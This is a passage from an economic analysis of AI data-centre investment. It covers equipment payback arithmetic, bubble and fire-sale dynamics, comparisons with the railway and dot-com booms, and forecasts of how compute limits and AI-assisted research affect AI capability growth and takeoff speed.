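The builders must earn these amounts after paying for electricity, staff and other running costs. If running costs took 40% of revenue, the builders would need revenue of $400 billion a year to have $240 billion left.

How long the equipment lasts matters much more than the interest rate. If it lasts five years, raising the rate from 8% to 12% adds about $26 billion to what the builders must recover each year. Shortening its life from five years to three, with the rate at 8%, adds $132 billion a year. Even if they paid no interest, the builders would have to recover $191 billion a year over five years, or $319 billion a year over three.

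Nobody knows how long servers will remain worth running. Alphabet assumes in its accounts that its servers generally last six years, but a server can become uneconomic while it still works, if a newer one does the same job with a fraction of the electricity. A shortage of computing capacity, however, could keep old chips profitable for longer than planned.

The calculation treats everything as equipment, which makes the payments too high. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that IT equipment is about two thirds of the cost of a data centre for AI training, and that land, buildings and power systems are the rest. If a third of the $957 billion buys assets that last 20 years, the payment at 8% falls from $240 billion to $192 billion.

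It also assumes that the equipment earns the same amount every year, which understates the earnings needed in the early years. If earnings fall by 20% a year as newer chips arrive, $957 billion of equipment that lasts five years has to earn $345 billion in the first year and $141 billion in the last. Taxes would raise these amounts, and selling the old equipment would lower them.

The payments also accumulate, because builders spend again every year. TrendForce estimates that the nine companies spent about $465 billion in 2025 and forecasts that they will spend $1.5 trillion in 2027. Paying off the spending from 2025 to 2027 at 8% over five years would require about $730 billion a year by 2028, or nearly $590 billion if a third of the spending goes into long-lived assets.

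### Is there enough revenue?

Total AI revenue is difficult to define. When an AI developer rents computers from a cloud company, it passes on part of what its customers pay, so adding the two companies' sales together would count that money twice. AI also brings in money indirectly. According to Fitzgerald, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that customers who spend on AI also buy more of the company's ordinary storage and networking.

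The median Ramp customer that pays for AI spends $16.32 per employee per month on it. If every firm spent at that rate, it would take about 1.2 billion employees to provide $240 billion a year. At the roughly $10,200 per employee per month that Ramp's top 1% spend, about 2 million employees would be enough. The builders therefore need many more firms to use AI heavily, but they don't need every firm in the world to use it. Business subscriptions don't have to cover the whole amount, because revenue also comes from consumers, advertising and AI that companies buy as part of other software.

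The hyperscalers' profits look more encouraging. Brill reports that since the end of 2024 their debt has grown by $365 billion and their EBITDA by $323 billion. EBITDA is profit before interest, tax and the falling value of equipment, so it is the right measure to compare with the payments above. The increase in EBITDA is more than the $240 billion for this year's spending and close to the $356 billion for 2025 and 2026 combined.

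However, this profit includes advertising and online shopping, which would have grown to some extent without AI, and it covers fewer companies than TrendForce does. It also isn't a good measure of how easily the companies can carry more debt, because a business that has to replace its servers every five years can't use all of its EBITDA to repay lenders.

The builders expect revenue to catch up with their spending. Jassy believes Amazon's cloud revenue can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would nearly double it in two years. Some products don't yet cover their costs. Meta's personal agent, Muse, needs so much computing that the company expects it to become profitable only after a tenfold cut in running costs. Meta hopes to achieve that within a year. Cheaper computing would help Muse, but it could also reduce what cloud companies can charge for the servers they already own.

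### Power, chips and construction

Supply delays can reduce spending on data centres even when the builder has plenty of money. In October Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. A few days later it announced a $25 billion bond sale. The lower forecast is not evidence of weak demand or scarce credit.

Electricity is one of the main physical limits on building data centres. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that American builders will complete 183 gigawatts of data centres by 2032. Running constantly, these would use about 1,600 terawatt-hours a year, roughly as much electricity as all American homes use today. Together with work on later projects, they would cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. He considers access to power, transmission lines and suitable sites to be as important to the expansion as better chips and models.

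The price of electricity matters much less than getting it on time. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the cost of a one-gigawatt campus at about $41 billion, of which some $27 billion is equipment. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running the campus constantly would use about $0.9 billion of electricity a year. If the equipment is ready but the power arrives a year late, and newer chills still make the equipment obsolete on the same date, the builder has four years instead of five to recover the equipment's cost. To return 8% a year, the equipment then has to earn $8.9 billion a year instead of $6.8 billion. Paying twice as much for electricity would add only about $0.9 billion a year, so the builder would do better to pay that than to wait.

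Such delays can cause financial trouble. Moltzen links to a report that a rating agency downgraded Edged Compute's debt after power for its data centre was delayed. ServerNews reports that Oracle may have to start paying for a delayed site in New Mexico before it is built.

More money can't quickly remove the limits on chips and power. If chip factories are full, builders with extra cash mostly bid up the price of chips, and a new power line can take years however much a company offers for it. Supply currently limits Microsoft more than financing does. Financing also limits CoreWeave, because at a financing cost of 15%, many data centres that Microsoft could build profitably would lose money.

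## What happens if AI investment collapses

Lenders became much choosier about AI projects in the autumn of 2026. Companies worldwide sold $113 billion of AI debt in June but only $23 billion in September (Parekh, 2026, *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*). Banks began to pull back (Mills, 2026, *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects*). Data centre and cloud shares fell after a downgrade by Barclays (Kobie, 2026, *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom*). The research firm Gartner estimated that $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending was at risk of a write-down (Dina, 2026, *AI infrastructure spending*).

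So far this is a squeeze on new projects, not a collapse. Microsoft still announced a $25 billion bond sale in November. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *The Perilous State of the AI Trade*, point out that CoreWeave pays about 7% on 96% of its debt, because most of its customers have top credit ratings. Investors want 15% to 16% on the plain bonds that would pay for its next data centres. Wall Street was split in mid-October over whether the warnings were another false alarm, as Ma (2026) reports in *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?*

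### How a boom feeds itself and turns

When AI shares rise, builders can raise money more cheaply. They order more chips, which increases chipmakers' profits. Investors take those profits as evidence that AI makes money, so shares rise again, even if adopters are buying no more AI than before.

Investment can fall even while demand keeps growing. Suppose a company owns 100 servers and replaces a fifth of them each year. If demand grows by 50%, it buys 20 servers as replacements and 50 to add capacity, for a total of 70. The next year it owns 150 servers. If demand then grows by only 10%, it buys 30 as replacements and 15 to add capacity, for a total of 45, which is 36% fewer than the year before.

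The chipmaker's shares then fall, builders find it harder to raise money, and the loop runs in reverse. BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* adds that shortages can make the reversal worse, because builders that fear running short commit to even more future capacity.

### The race for a few dominant positions

*The AI investment race*, a BIS working paper (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), models the boom as a contest in which a few companies will end up with most of the revenue. In the model, each company considers what it could win by spending more, but not what its rivals would lose.

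A textbook contest, much simpler than the one in *The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026), shows why this leads to too much spending. Four companies split $1 trillion of future profit in proportion to what each invests. Each company's best choice is to invest $187.5 billion, which leaves it $62.5 billion after costs. If all four halved their spending, their shares would stay the same and each would keep about $156 billion. But a company that halved its spending alone would get only a seventh of the profit and keep $49 billion. Goswami calls this a strategic trap and argues that such a boom is not necessarily irrational or disastrous.

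If AI then earns only half as much as the four companies hoped, they will have spent $750 billion to share $500 billion. The BIS ran a similar test with Rungcharoenkitkul's model, halving AI's productivity and withdrawing some of the financing. It found that the whole sector's revenue could fall short of its investment and debt payments.

Data centres produce something useful, so not all of the spending on them is wasteful, unlike in the textbook contest, where companies can only take profit from each other. Rungcharoenkitkul estimates that investment is about 1.5 times the level that would be best for society on conservative assumptions, and about three times that level if customers respond less to lower prices. If these ratios applied to the $957 billion that nine cloud companies are spending in 2026, the excess would be about $320 billion in the first case and $640 billion in the second.

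The price elasticity of demand determines whether new capacity creates revenue or mostly takes it from rivals. If customers buy 2% more whenever the price falls by 1%, builders that double their capacity can sell all of it by cutting prices by 29%, and their revenue rises by 41%. If customers buy only 0.5% more, builders have to cut prices by 75%, and their revenue halves.

In the model, three features of the boom make a bust more likely or more damaging. Companies commit money early to get ahead, before they know how much customers will pay. They also borrow, and may be unable to repay if customers pay less than expected. Finally, they own stakes in one another, so one company's failure can hurt its suppliers and shareholders, especially when a few companies dominate the network.

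A company that can't repay its debts may have to sell its equipment for far less than its normal value, which is known as a fire sale. *The AI investment race* cites a 1992 article by the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny that explains why prices fall so far. The buyers who could make the best use of specialised equipment are usually in the same industry, and they are short of cash at the same time as the seller.

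For example, a builder owes $7 billion on chips that would normally be worth $8 billion, and it has to sell them. Its rivals can't afford them, so an outsider buys them for $4 billion. A second builder owes $5 billion on similar chips. Its lender now values those at $4 billion too and refuses to renew the loan, so the second builder also has to sell. With less debt, both could have waited for prices to recover.

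### How firm are these estimates?

Companies are competing on the assumption that only a few of them will win. *Neural Network Effects*, from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, treats this as an open question. Kshirsagar and Chen argue in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025) that models are becoming interchangeable, but that customers will find it hard to switch suppliers once they have built their work around one model. They expected capabilities to plateau, which hasn't happened. If several suppliers' models remain similarly capable, companies have less to gain from racing, but price competition would also leave them less profit to repay lenders.

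How far prices fall in a fire sale depends on how specialised the equipment is. An AI chip is of little use to a steelmaker, but most AI developers could use it. A buyer with plenty of cash could therefore keep the price from falling very far, unless it had also lost confidence in AI.

The most uncertain number is the efficient level itself, because it depends on how much AI is worth to society. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) works backwards from spending to the benefits that would justify it. In its model, a company keeps investing until the last dollar just pays for itself, and the amount of capital it wants rises in proportion to its productivity. The investment expected through 2027 is justified only if productivity in the AI sector rises to about 2.7 times its earlier level, which would add about 5% to GDP by 2030. Further jumps in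 productivity could add as much as 58%.

This calculation shows what companies would have to believe if they were investing sensibly, but not whether those beliefs are correct. It also leaves out competition between companies. If they spend partly to keep up with their rivals, the same investment implies a smaller expected gain.

A better argument for the spending is that users may gain more than builders earn. American employees earn roughly $15 trillion a year in pay and benefits, and workers think AI saves 2.1% of work hours. If employers put that time to good use, it is worth about $300 billion a year, without counting other countries or use at home. That is more than the roughly $240 billion a year that the nine companies need to recover their 2026 spending, though that figure doesn't include their spending in other years.

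Lenders can't collect the value of the time that users save, so an investment can be good for society and still ruin the people who paid for it.

### British railways in the 1840s

Britain had 2,240 miles of railway in service in 1844 and 6,890 in 1851. *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) reports that promoters typically promised that a new line would cost £20,000 a mile to build and bring in gross revenue of £2,000 a mile each year, or 10% of the construction cost. The new lines actually cost £30,000 to £40,000 a mile and brought in about £1,000 to £1,500 a year, or 2.5% to 5%. An index of railway shares fell by 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849.

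Odlyzko argues that expansion itself was the main cause of the railway collapse, though many people blamed fraud. Even well-run, profitable railways saw their profits fall sharply after they built branches and bought other lines. According to Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010), investors should have seen the problem, because reliable figures showed that there would not be enough demand. Nobody has equally good figures for AI demand, since people keep finding new uses for AI.

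Use of the railways kept growing throughout. Total revenue, calculated from Odlyzko's figures for mileage and revenue per mile, doubled between 1844 and 1851, while the length of track tripled. Companies kept opening lines long after their shares had peaked, with the largest annual increase, nearly 1,200 miles, in 1848.

The damage from Britain's railway mania of the 1840s spread well beyond shareholders. According to *Revolutionary road*, investment rose from 5% to 13% of British GDP between 1844 and 1847, then fell by half, and unemployment doubled. Other economic troubles also contributed. Britain still gained what Odlyzko calls "a nationwide communication network of great utility". An earlier railway mania, in the 1830s, was also huge and speculative, but its investors eventually did well.

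### Telecoms and the dot-com boom

American telecom investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s, according to Wachter and Wachter. Equipment makers lent their customers billions of dollars to buy equipment, as Kshirsagar and Chen describe. When the customers failed, the makers lost that money, and much of the demand turned out never to have been real. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002.

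Aldasoro and colleagues compare AI with six earlier investment booms in four countries. By mid-2025, spending on American data centres and factories for IT equipment had reached about 1% of GDP. The increase in IT investment during the dot-com boom was twice as large, and the booms in Japanese commercial property and Australian mining were more than five times as large.

Across six investment booms, GDP growth was on average more than one percentage point lower in the year after the boom than during it. The largest slowdown followed the dot-com boom, which was fairly small, so the size of a boom is a poor guide to how much growth slows afterwards. With only six cases, one unusual recession can change the average a lot.

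AI spending has grown quickly since Aldasoro and colleagues made this comparison. Wachter and Wachter put the capital expenditure of the five largest American builders at 0.6% of US GDP in 2022, 1.2% in 2025 and 2.4% in 2026. The total increase of 1.8 percentage points is close to that of the dot-com boom. Their measure differs from Aldasoro and colleagues' because it counts these companies' spending worldwide but leaves out other builders.

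If the five companies halved their spending, the direct loss would be at most 1.2% of GDP. Part of it would fall on the Asian countries that make much of the equipment. Falling share prices could add to the damage, because American households' shareholdings have more than doubled relative to income since 2010, according to the BIS.

### The first months of a collapse

Share prices and new borrowing would fall first. Zhang Tao, the BIS representative for Asia and the Pacific, warned that a correction could unwind "much faster than previous banking crisis episodes" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*). Much of the money invested in AI comes from hedge funds and private credit, which regulators watch less closely than banks.

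The largest builders could keep building for a while without outside money, but they would have to give up most of their planned growth. The four biggest together still had cash left after capital expenditure in the year to September.

Smaller companies would be in more trouble. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) finds that weaknesses vary across the industry. Leading chipmakers already earn large profits, while data-centre developers may face power shortages and AI start-ups may have products that anyone can copy. The investor's essay *Circular Deals & Supply Chain Dynamics* describes how hyperscalers passed much of the risk of weak demand to smaller cloud companies and chipmakers in 2025. BIS also worries about engineering and construction contractors, which have weak finances and depend on the hyperscalers' orders.

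Adopters would probably find it harder to borrow before they saw any benefit from cheaper AI. BIS reports that private credit funds have put about 15% of their loans into AI and IT, and that they also lend to small and medium-sized firms. A fund that loses money on a data centre may have less to lend to a furniture maker unconnected to AI.

Computing capacity, however, would keep growing. An unfinished data centre earns nothing, so many owners would finish those that were nearly complete, much as the railways kept opening lines until 1851.

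### Would adopters get cheap AI?

How a collapse would affect AI capacity and prices depends on its cause. If adopters bought less AI than builders expected, there would be spare capacity and prices would fall. But if lenders pulled back while demand was still growing, there would be too few servers and prices could rise. Capacity is scarce now, so a purely financial collapse this winter would probably make AI more expensive than it would otherwise be.

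A surplus of computing capacity could make prices fall a long way. The owner of a data centre can't get back the money it spent on chips, so it should keep them running as long as customers cover the running costs. If those costs are 40% of revenue, the price can fall by 60% before the owner would be better off switching the chips off. Prices would fall less if suppliers were already selling below cost.

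A surplus of chips would not last nearly as long as a surplus of fibre. Arab News' *The AI bubble's shaky math* points out that much of the fibre from the dot-com era still carries traffic, because companies could keep upgrading the electronics attached to it. The next table shows how much of the five largest American builders' equipment would remain if they bought nothing after 2026. It counts all their capital expenditure since 2022, taken from Wachter and Wachter, as equipment.

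| End of year | Equipment lasts five years | Equipment lasts three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100% | 100% |
| 2027 | 91% | 83% |
| 2028 | 82% | 55% |
| 2029 | 68% | 0% |
| 2030 | 45% | 0% |

Capacity holds up well at first because nearly half of the spending since 2022 took place in 2026. If customers needed only two thirds of the capacity in place at the end of that year, and their needs grew by 10% a year, the surplus would last about two years with equipment that lasts five years, and little more than one year with equipment that lasts three.

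Kshirsagar and Chen put the useful life of AI chips at only one to three years. They cite an unnamed Google engineer's estimate that heavily used chips physically wear out within three years, and calculate that producing text on three-year-old chips costs about five times as much as on new ones. But old chips become uncompetitive only when rivals install better ones. That would happen more slowly in a collapse, so chips might stay useful for longer than in a boom.

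For many adopters, cheaper AI would not make up for more expensive credit. If the cost of funds for the firm with the $1 million integration project rises from 8% to 12%, the project's value falls from $284,000 to about $101,000. Halving the price of AI would offset this loss only if the firm spent at least $100,000 a year on AI. Firms that use AI heavily and have their own cash would gain most from a collapse, while those that still need to borrow for integration could lose even if AI became much cheaper.

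### What would last

An AI supplier's service could continue after bankruptcy, because whoever bought its trained model could keep running it for little more than the cost of computing and staff. But the new owner might stop improving the model or raise its price. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from CITP, a Princeton research centre, warns that accounting rules can hide the true cost of AI for three to six years while customers sign long contracts and build their systems around it. Those customers would then have to pay more or redo part of their integration work.

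A collapse in investment would probably disrupt the supply of new models for longer than it disrupted existing services. A developer that runs short of money can postpone training its next model, but it can't stop serving customers without losing its income. Users might notice little for months and then find new models arriving less often. Cheaper computing would let developers that still had money do more training with it, so training would fall less than spending. *After the AI Crash* (2026) proposes that Congress turn stranded data centres into a public cloud and keep funding AI research for public purposes.

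Kshirsagar and Chen are only partly right to argue that a surplus of short-lived chips can't help new competitors the way surplus telecom networks did. A newcomer that bought a bankrupt data center could replace the chips and keep the building and its power connection.

Adopters would also keep the software and skills they had already built, and some would continue adding to them, as American farmers continued buying tractors during the Great Depression. British electrification took far longer to recover from the crash of 1882, but that crash came when electricity was just starting to spread, whereas about two in five American workers already use AI.

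## How limits on spending change forecasts of AI capability

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a funding squeeze would delay new AI models. The paper measures capability by time horizon, the length of task an AI system completes at a stated success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it.

The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long skilled people take to complete more than a hundred software tasks, gives AI models the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time people take. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has a predicted 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, though the model itself usually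 finishes much sooner. Between 2019 and 2025, the 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months.

### From compute to time horizon

The amount of calculation that developers buy, usually called compute, affects the time horizon in two ways. Developers use some of it to train the model and some to run experiments that lead to better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues write the effect of training as

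Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. If a new method reaches the same ability with half the compute, A has doubled. F can be any smooth function. Algorithms improve according to

growth rate of A = constant × E^λ / A^β

E is the compute used for experiments, and λ and β are positive numbers. More experiments bring faster progress, but dividing by A^β means each further improvement is harder to find.

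1. Suppose that E grows at a steady rate g. If A grows too slowly to keep up, the fraction E^λ/A^β rises and A speeds up. If A grows too fast, the fraction falls and A slows down. A therefore settles at a growth rate of (λ/β) × g.
2. When two quantities are multiplied, their growth rates add. If training compute also grows at g, then A × C grows at (1 + λ/β) × g.
3. Suppose that a 1% increase in A × C raises the time horizon by γ%. The time horizon then grows at γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.
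4. Compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been roughly constant. If it stays constant, the time horizon's growth rate will remain proportional to that of compute.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. Multiplying γ by 1 + λ/β gives 0.89, so the time horizon grows almost as fast as compute.

These are compound growth rates, so if compute has been quadrupling every year, halving its growth rate means it doubles every year. The table shows how slower compute growth would affect a time horizon that has been doubling every seven months. In the last row, builders spend the same number of dollars each year, and each dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute as the year before (an invented figure).

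| | Compute multiplies each year by | Time horizon doubles every | Time horizon after 3.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past growth continues | 4 | 7 months | 64 times as long |
| Growth rate halves | 2 | 14 months | 8 times as long |
| Spending stays flat | 1.4 | 29 months | 2.7 times as long |

If compute itself stopped growing, algorithms would still improve, but more and more slowly.

### A test on two families of models

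Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this theory on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of downloadable models. Within each family, the developer used nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both.

Straight lines with a single shared slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups, and 95% after correcting for models whose developers had not balanced model size and training data efficiently. The slope of 0.454 means that ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long.

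*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple mechanism that would produce such a line. Suppose a task consists of many steps, and one mistake ruins it. A model that makes a mistake on 1% of steps has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one that makes a mistake on 0.5% has an even chance of completing 138. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the time horizon, and error rates tend to fall steadily as compute multiplies. But by the standard estimate the paper uses, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. The slope that Whitfill and colleagues found implies that doubling the time horizon takes only 4.6 times as much, so the mechanism explains the line's straightness better than its steepness.

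The test has weaknesses. Most time horizons were inferred from scores on other tests, and the largest models fall somewhat below the line. More importantly, each family keeps its algorithms fixed, so the test can't show whether better algorithms depend on compute for experiments. The main evidence that they do is that compute and time horizons grew together. But research staff also grew steadily in those years (by about 1.6 times a year at OpenAI), so the historical trend alone can't show whether compute or staff mattered more.

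### The forecast of a delay until 2033

Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute from OpenAI's spending projection to 2030, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. In this projection, compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and then slows.

If spending limits slow progress, AI would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the past trend suggests. At 80% reliability, it would reach the same milestone seven years later than the trend suggests.

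A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them comes after it begins. If the growth rate halves at the start of 2028, AI reaches a milestone due in 2029 a year late and one due in 2032 four years late. A milestone due in 2027 isn't delayed. A model's 80% time horizon is shorter than its 50% time horizon, so when growth slows it has further to go to reach the same length.

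Whitfill and colleagues also considered the case where human researchers help improve algorithms. Halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, and its doubling time rises from seven months to about 13. If additional compute brings diminishing returns, as the flattening at the top of the graph might suggest, the delay for one-week tasks grows from two years to seven.

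### Has the slowdown appeared?

Time horizons have grown faster than the old trend. In January METR (2026) estimated that they had doubled every 197 days over the whole period but every 131 days since 2023. METR has seen no evidence of the exponential growth slowing.

Cotra had predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By February, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. Reaching a working month, or about 170 hours, would take another 3.8 doublings. AI would reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability in mid-2027 if each doubling takes 131 days, or in early 2028 if each takes 197 days.

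The projected slowdown could therefore come too late to delay this milestone much, and the milestone now looks likely well before 2033. The slowdown could still delay AI's ability to complete longer tasks and to work more reliably, since both depend on compute in the 2030s.

This extrapolation starts from a very uncertain number. The estimated time horizon for Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours because the test contained few tasks long enough to challenge it. Tenfold increases in the time horizon also vary in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The long-run trend includes that easier stretch, so extrapolating from it may overstate future progress.

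METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

Spending hasn't slowed yet, but if TrendForce's forecast for the nine large cloud companies is right, the compound growth rate of their capital expenditure will fall by about a third next year. The forecast is only a rough check on OpenAI's projection because it also covers computers that serve customers. The projection also had compute growing at about its old rate until 2028, so two years of heavy spending don't rule out the later slowdown.

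Time horizons have recently been growing about 1.5 times as fast as over the whole period, which does not fit the theory well. If their growth is strictly proportional to compute growth, compute growth should have accelerated by the same factor, but Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that it has not accelerated.

A new training method is one possible explanation for faster progress in AI. The research group Epoch AI found that several measures of capability began to improve faster around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. Developers train these models to work through a problem before answering, largely by rewarding correct solutions. Capability growth could return to its old rate once developers have adopted the method. But if AI is now doing much of the research, the growth of compute is no longer enough to forecast capability.

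### Software-only acceleration

The main objection to the forecast is that AI could speed up AI research through better algorithms, without more computing hardware. Better algorithms would make AI better at research, and it would then find still better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that only compute for experiments limits algorithmic progress. They acknowledge that the forecast applies only until such a feedback loop begins.

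Their version with human researchers can show what the loop would need. It uses an estimate that labour accounts for 67% of research effort at OpenAI and experimental compute for 33%. Suppose that AI supplies the labour, compute is fixed, and effective labour grows in proportion to A^θ. Then

growth rate of A = constant × A^(0.67 × θ × λ - β)

Progress speeds up if the exponent is above zero and slows down if it is below. With λ/β at 0.95, the exponent is zero at θ = 1.57, so for progress to speed up, each doubling of algorithmic quality would have to make the AI workforce almost three times as productive. If each doubling made the workforce only twice as productive, AI would still speed up research, but progress would gradually slow as ideas became harder to find.

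The usual reply is that experiments need compute, because researchers have to train a model to find out whether a new training method works. If a laboratory suddenly had ten times as many researchers and no more chips, the researchers would have to run smaller experiments or wait their turn. Experiments already use most of the compute that OpenAI devotes to research and training. The benefits of some methods also appear only in very large models, so small experiments wouldn't detect them.

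The strength of this reply depends on how easily researchers' work can replace compute. The calculation above assumes it can do so fairly easily, for example when researchers choose better experiments or find errors before a long training run. If the elasticity of substitution were as low as the 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues found in software development, even unlimited research labour would add only 26% to research effort, assuming equal weights on labour and compute.

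### How much AI research AI already does

AI's effect on AI research already seems to be larger than that. METR staff, who worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks this autumn, estimate that scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

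Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what it would take to double the pace of AI progress. Progress comes from better algorithms and from growth in training compute. If the two used to contribute equally and compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. If labour and experimental compute matter equally to research, tripling the research effort with the same compute takes nine times as much labour. Ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra puts the necessary increase in labour today at about tenfold.

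These estimates are evidence against the view that compute strictly limits research. If labour and compute have equal weights, extra labour could triple research effort only if the elasticity of substitution between them were above about 0.6. Davidson draws a similar conclusion but thinks a shortage of compute could still limit progress later. He thinks it "still could go either way" whether the feedback loop will strengthen or fade.

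The evidence for AI R&D acceleration is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also could not observe what Anthropic would have achieved without AI. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only a factor of 1.4.

OpenAI has released more detail about its own work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises OpenAI's November report on tasks that its researchers delegated to AI agents:

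| Time the task would take a person | Completed unaided in March | Completed unaided in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting a logistic curve to each month's two figures gives a rough time horizon for real research work. At 50% reliability, the horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months, much like METR's trend. At 80% reliability, it rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% figures are less certain because they are extrapolations to tasks much shorter than those in the table.

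Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He compares an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours, inferred from benchmark scores, with an estimate of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's own tasks, which is 133 times shorter. The gap is a good reason not to treat METR's time horizon as the length of job that a firm can safely hand over to AI. But researchers may delegate harder tasks as agents improve, which would hide some of the improvement, and some tasks may be impossible for anyone.

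OpenAI's success rates could also exaggerate progress, because researchers may have learned which tasks to delegate to the agents, whose results vary a lot by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks involving the software that runs finished models.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem of a changing mix of tasks by giving every researcher the same task. In the experiment, researchers had eight working hours to make a training program run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results. This was a pilot with one clearly defined task, and finding a worthwhile question is usually harder.

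Choosing good experiments matters especially if compute is scarce. If AI agents chose them so well that a laboratory learned twice as much from the same experimental compute, the effect in Whitfill and colleagues' model would be the same as doubling that compute. The time horizon would eventually be about 1.35 times as long, equivalent to about three months of progress on the old trend.

A single gain of this size couldn't make up for years of slower spending. If compute doubled every year instead of quadrupling, experiments would have to become about four times as efficient every year to compensate. Gains like that can't continue indefinitely, because even a perfectly chosen experiment takes some compute to run.

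### Laboratories as their own first adopters

An AI laboratory can use a new model before releasing it to customers. Its research is already digital, its staff know the model's weaknesses, and it doesn't need to send confidential data to a supplier. Failures also do less harm than they would in a payroll system, because a failed experiment only wastes some computing time. The laboratory therefore avoids much of the complementary investment that slows adoption at a bank or a factory.

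OpenAI's researchers use far more AI than people at other firms. In October the median researcher's agents used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $50,000 in a working month. That is about five times the spending per employee at the heaviest 1% of Ramp's customers and 3,000 times that at the median customer. OpenAI's actual cost is lower than list price because it runs its own models.

The change has also been quick. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Even so, few ordinary firms could reorganise a quarter of their work in six months. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported strong progress towards the company's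 goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but warned that other bottlenecks would probably hold back the overall pace of research.

Some integration problems remain. OpenAI's researchers complained about agents' poor research judgment and "AI slop", and people still have to check the results. After OpenAI released a collection of AI-generated mathematics in October, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others on the same day.

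Slow adoption elsewhere can limit how much compute a laboratory can afford, though it doesn't stop the laboratory from using its own models. A laboratory that spends $10 billion on compute for research and training in one year and doubles its spending every year will need $80 billion in the fourth year. The money has to come from customers or from investors who expect customers to pay later. Fogelson and colleagues point out that exponential growth in compute can continue only if revenue grows fast enough to justify it.

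Investors can cover an AI laboratory's losses for years, so weak adoption may not affect its research immediately. When it does, the laboratory has to choose between using its chips for experiments and using them to serve paying customers. A laboratory that is short of cash may have to put customers first, even if its own agents could make better use of the chips.

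## How slow adoption changes forecasts of takeoff speed

Forecasters who agree about how fast AI will improve can still disagree by decades about when it will transform the economy, because they assume different delays before firms adopt it. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff and *GATE* (2025), a model by the research group Epoch AI, both leave out most of that delay. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the delay to last for decades.

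### Davidson's model

The *Takeoff speeds report* starts from a gap in computation. Training AI that can do all cognitive tasks takes more calculation than training AI that can do 20% of them. Developers cross the gap by spending more, buying better chips and improving their algorithms. These three effects multiply, so their growth rates add:

years to cross the gap = ln(gap)/(growth of spending + growth of chip performance per dollar + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

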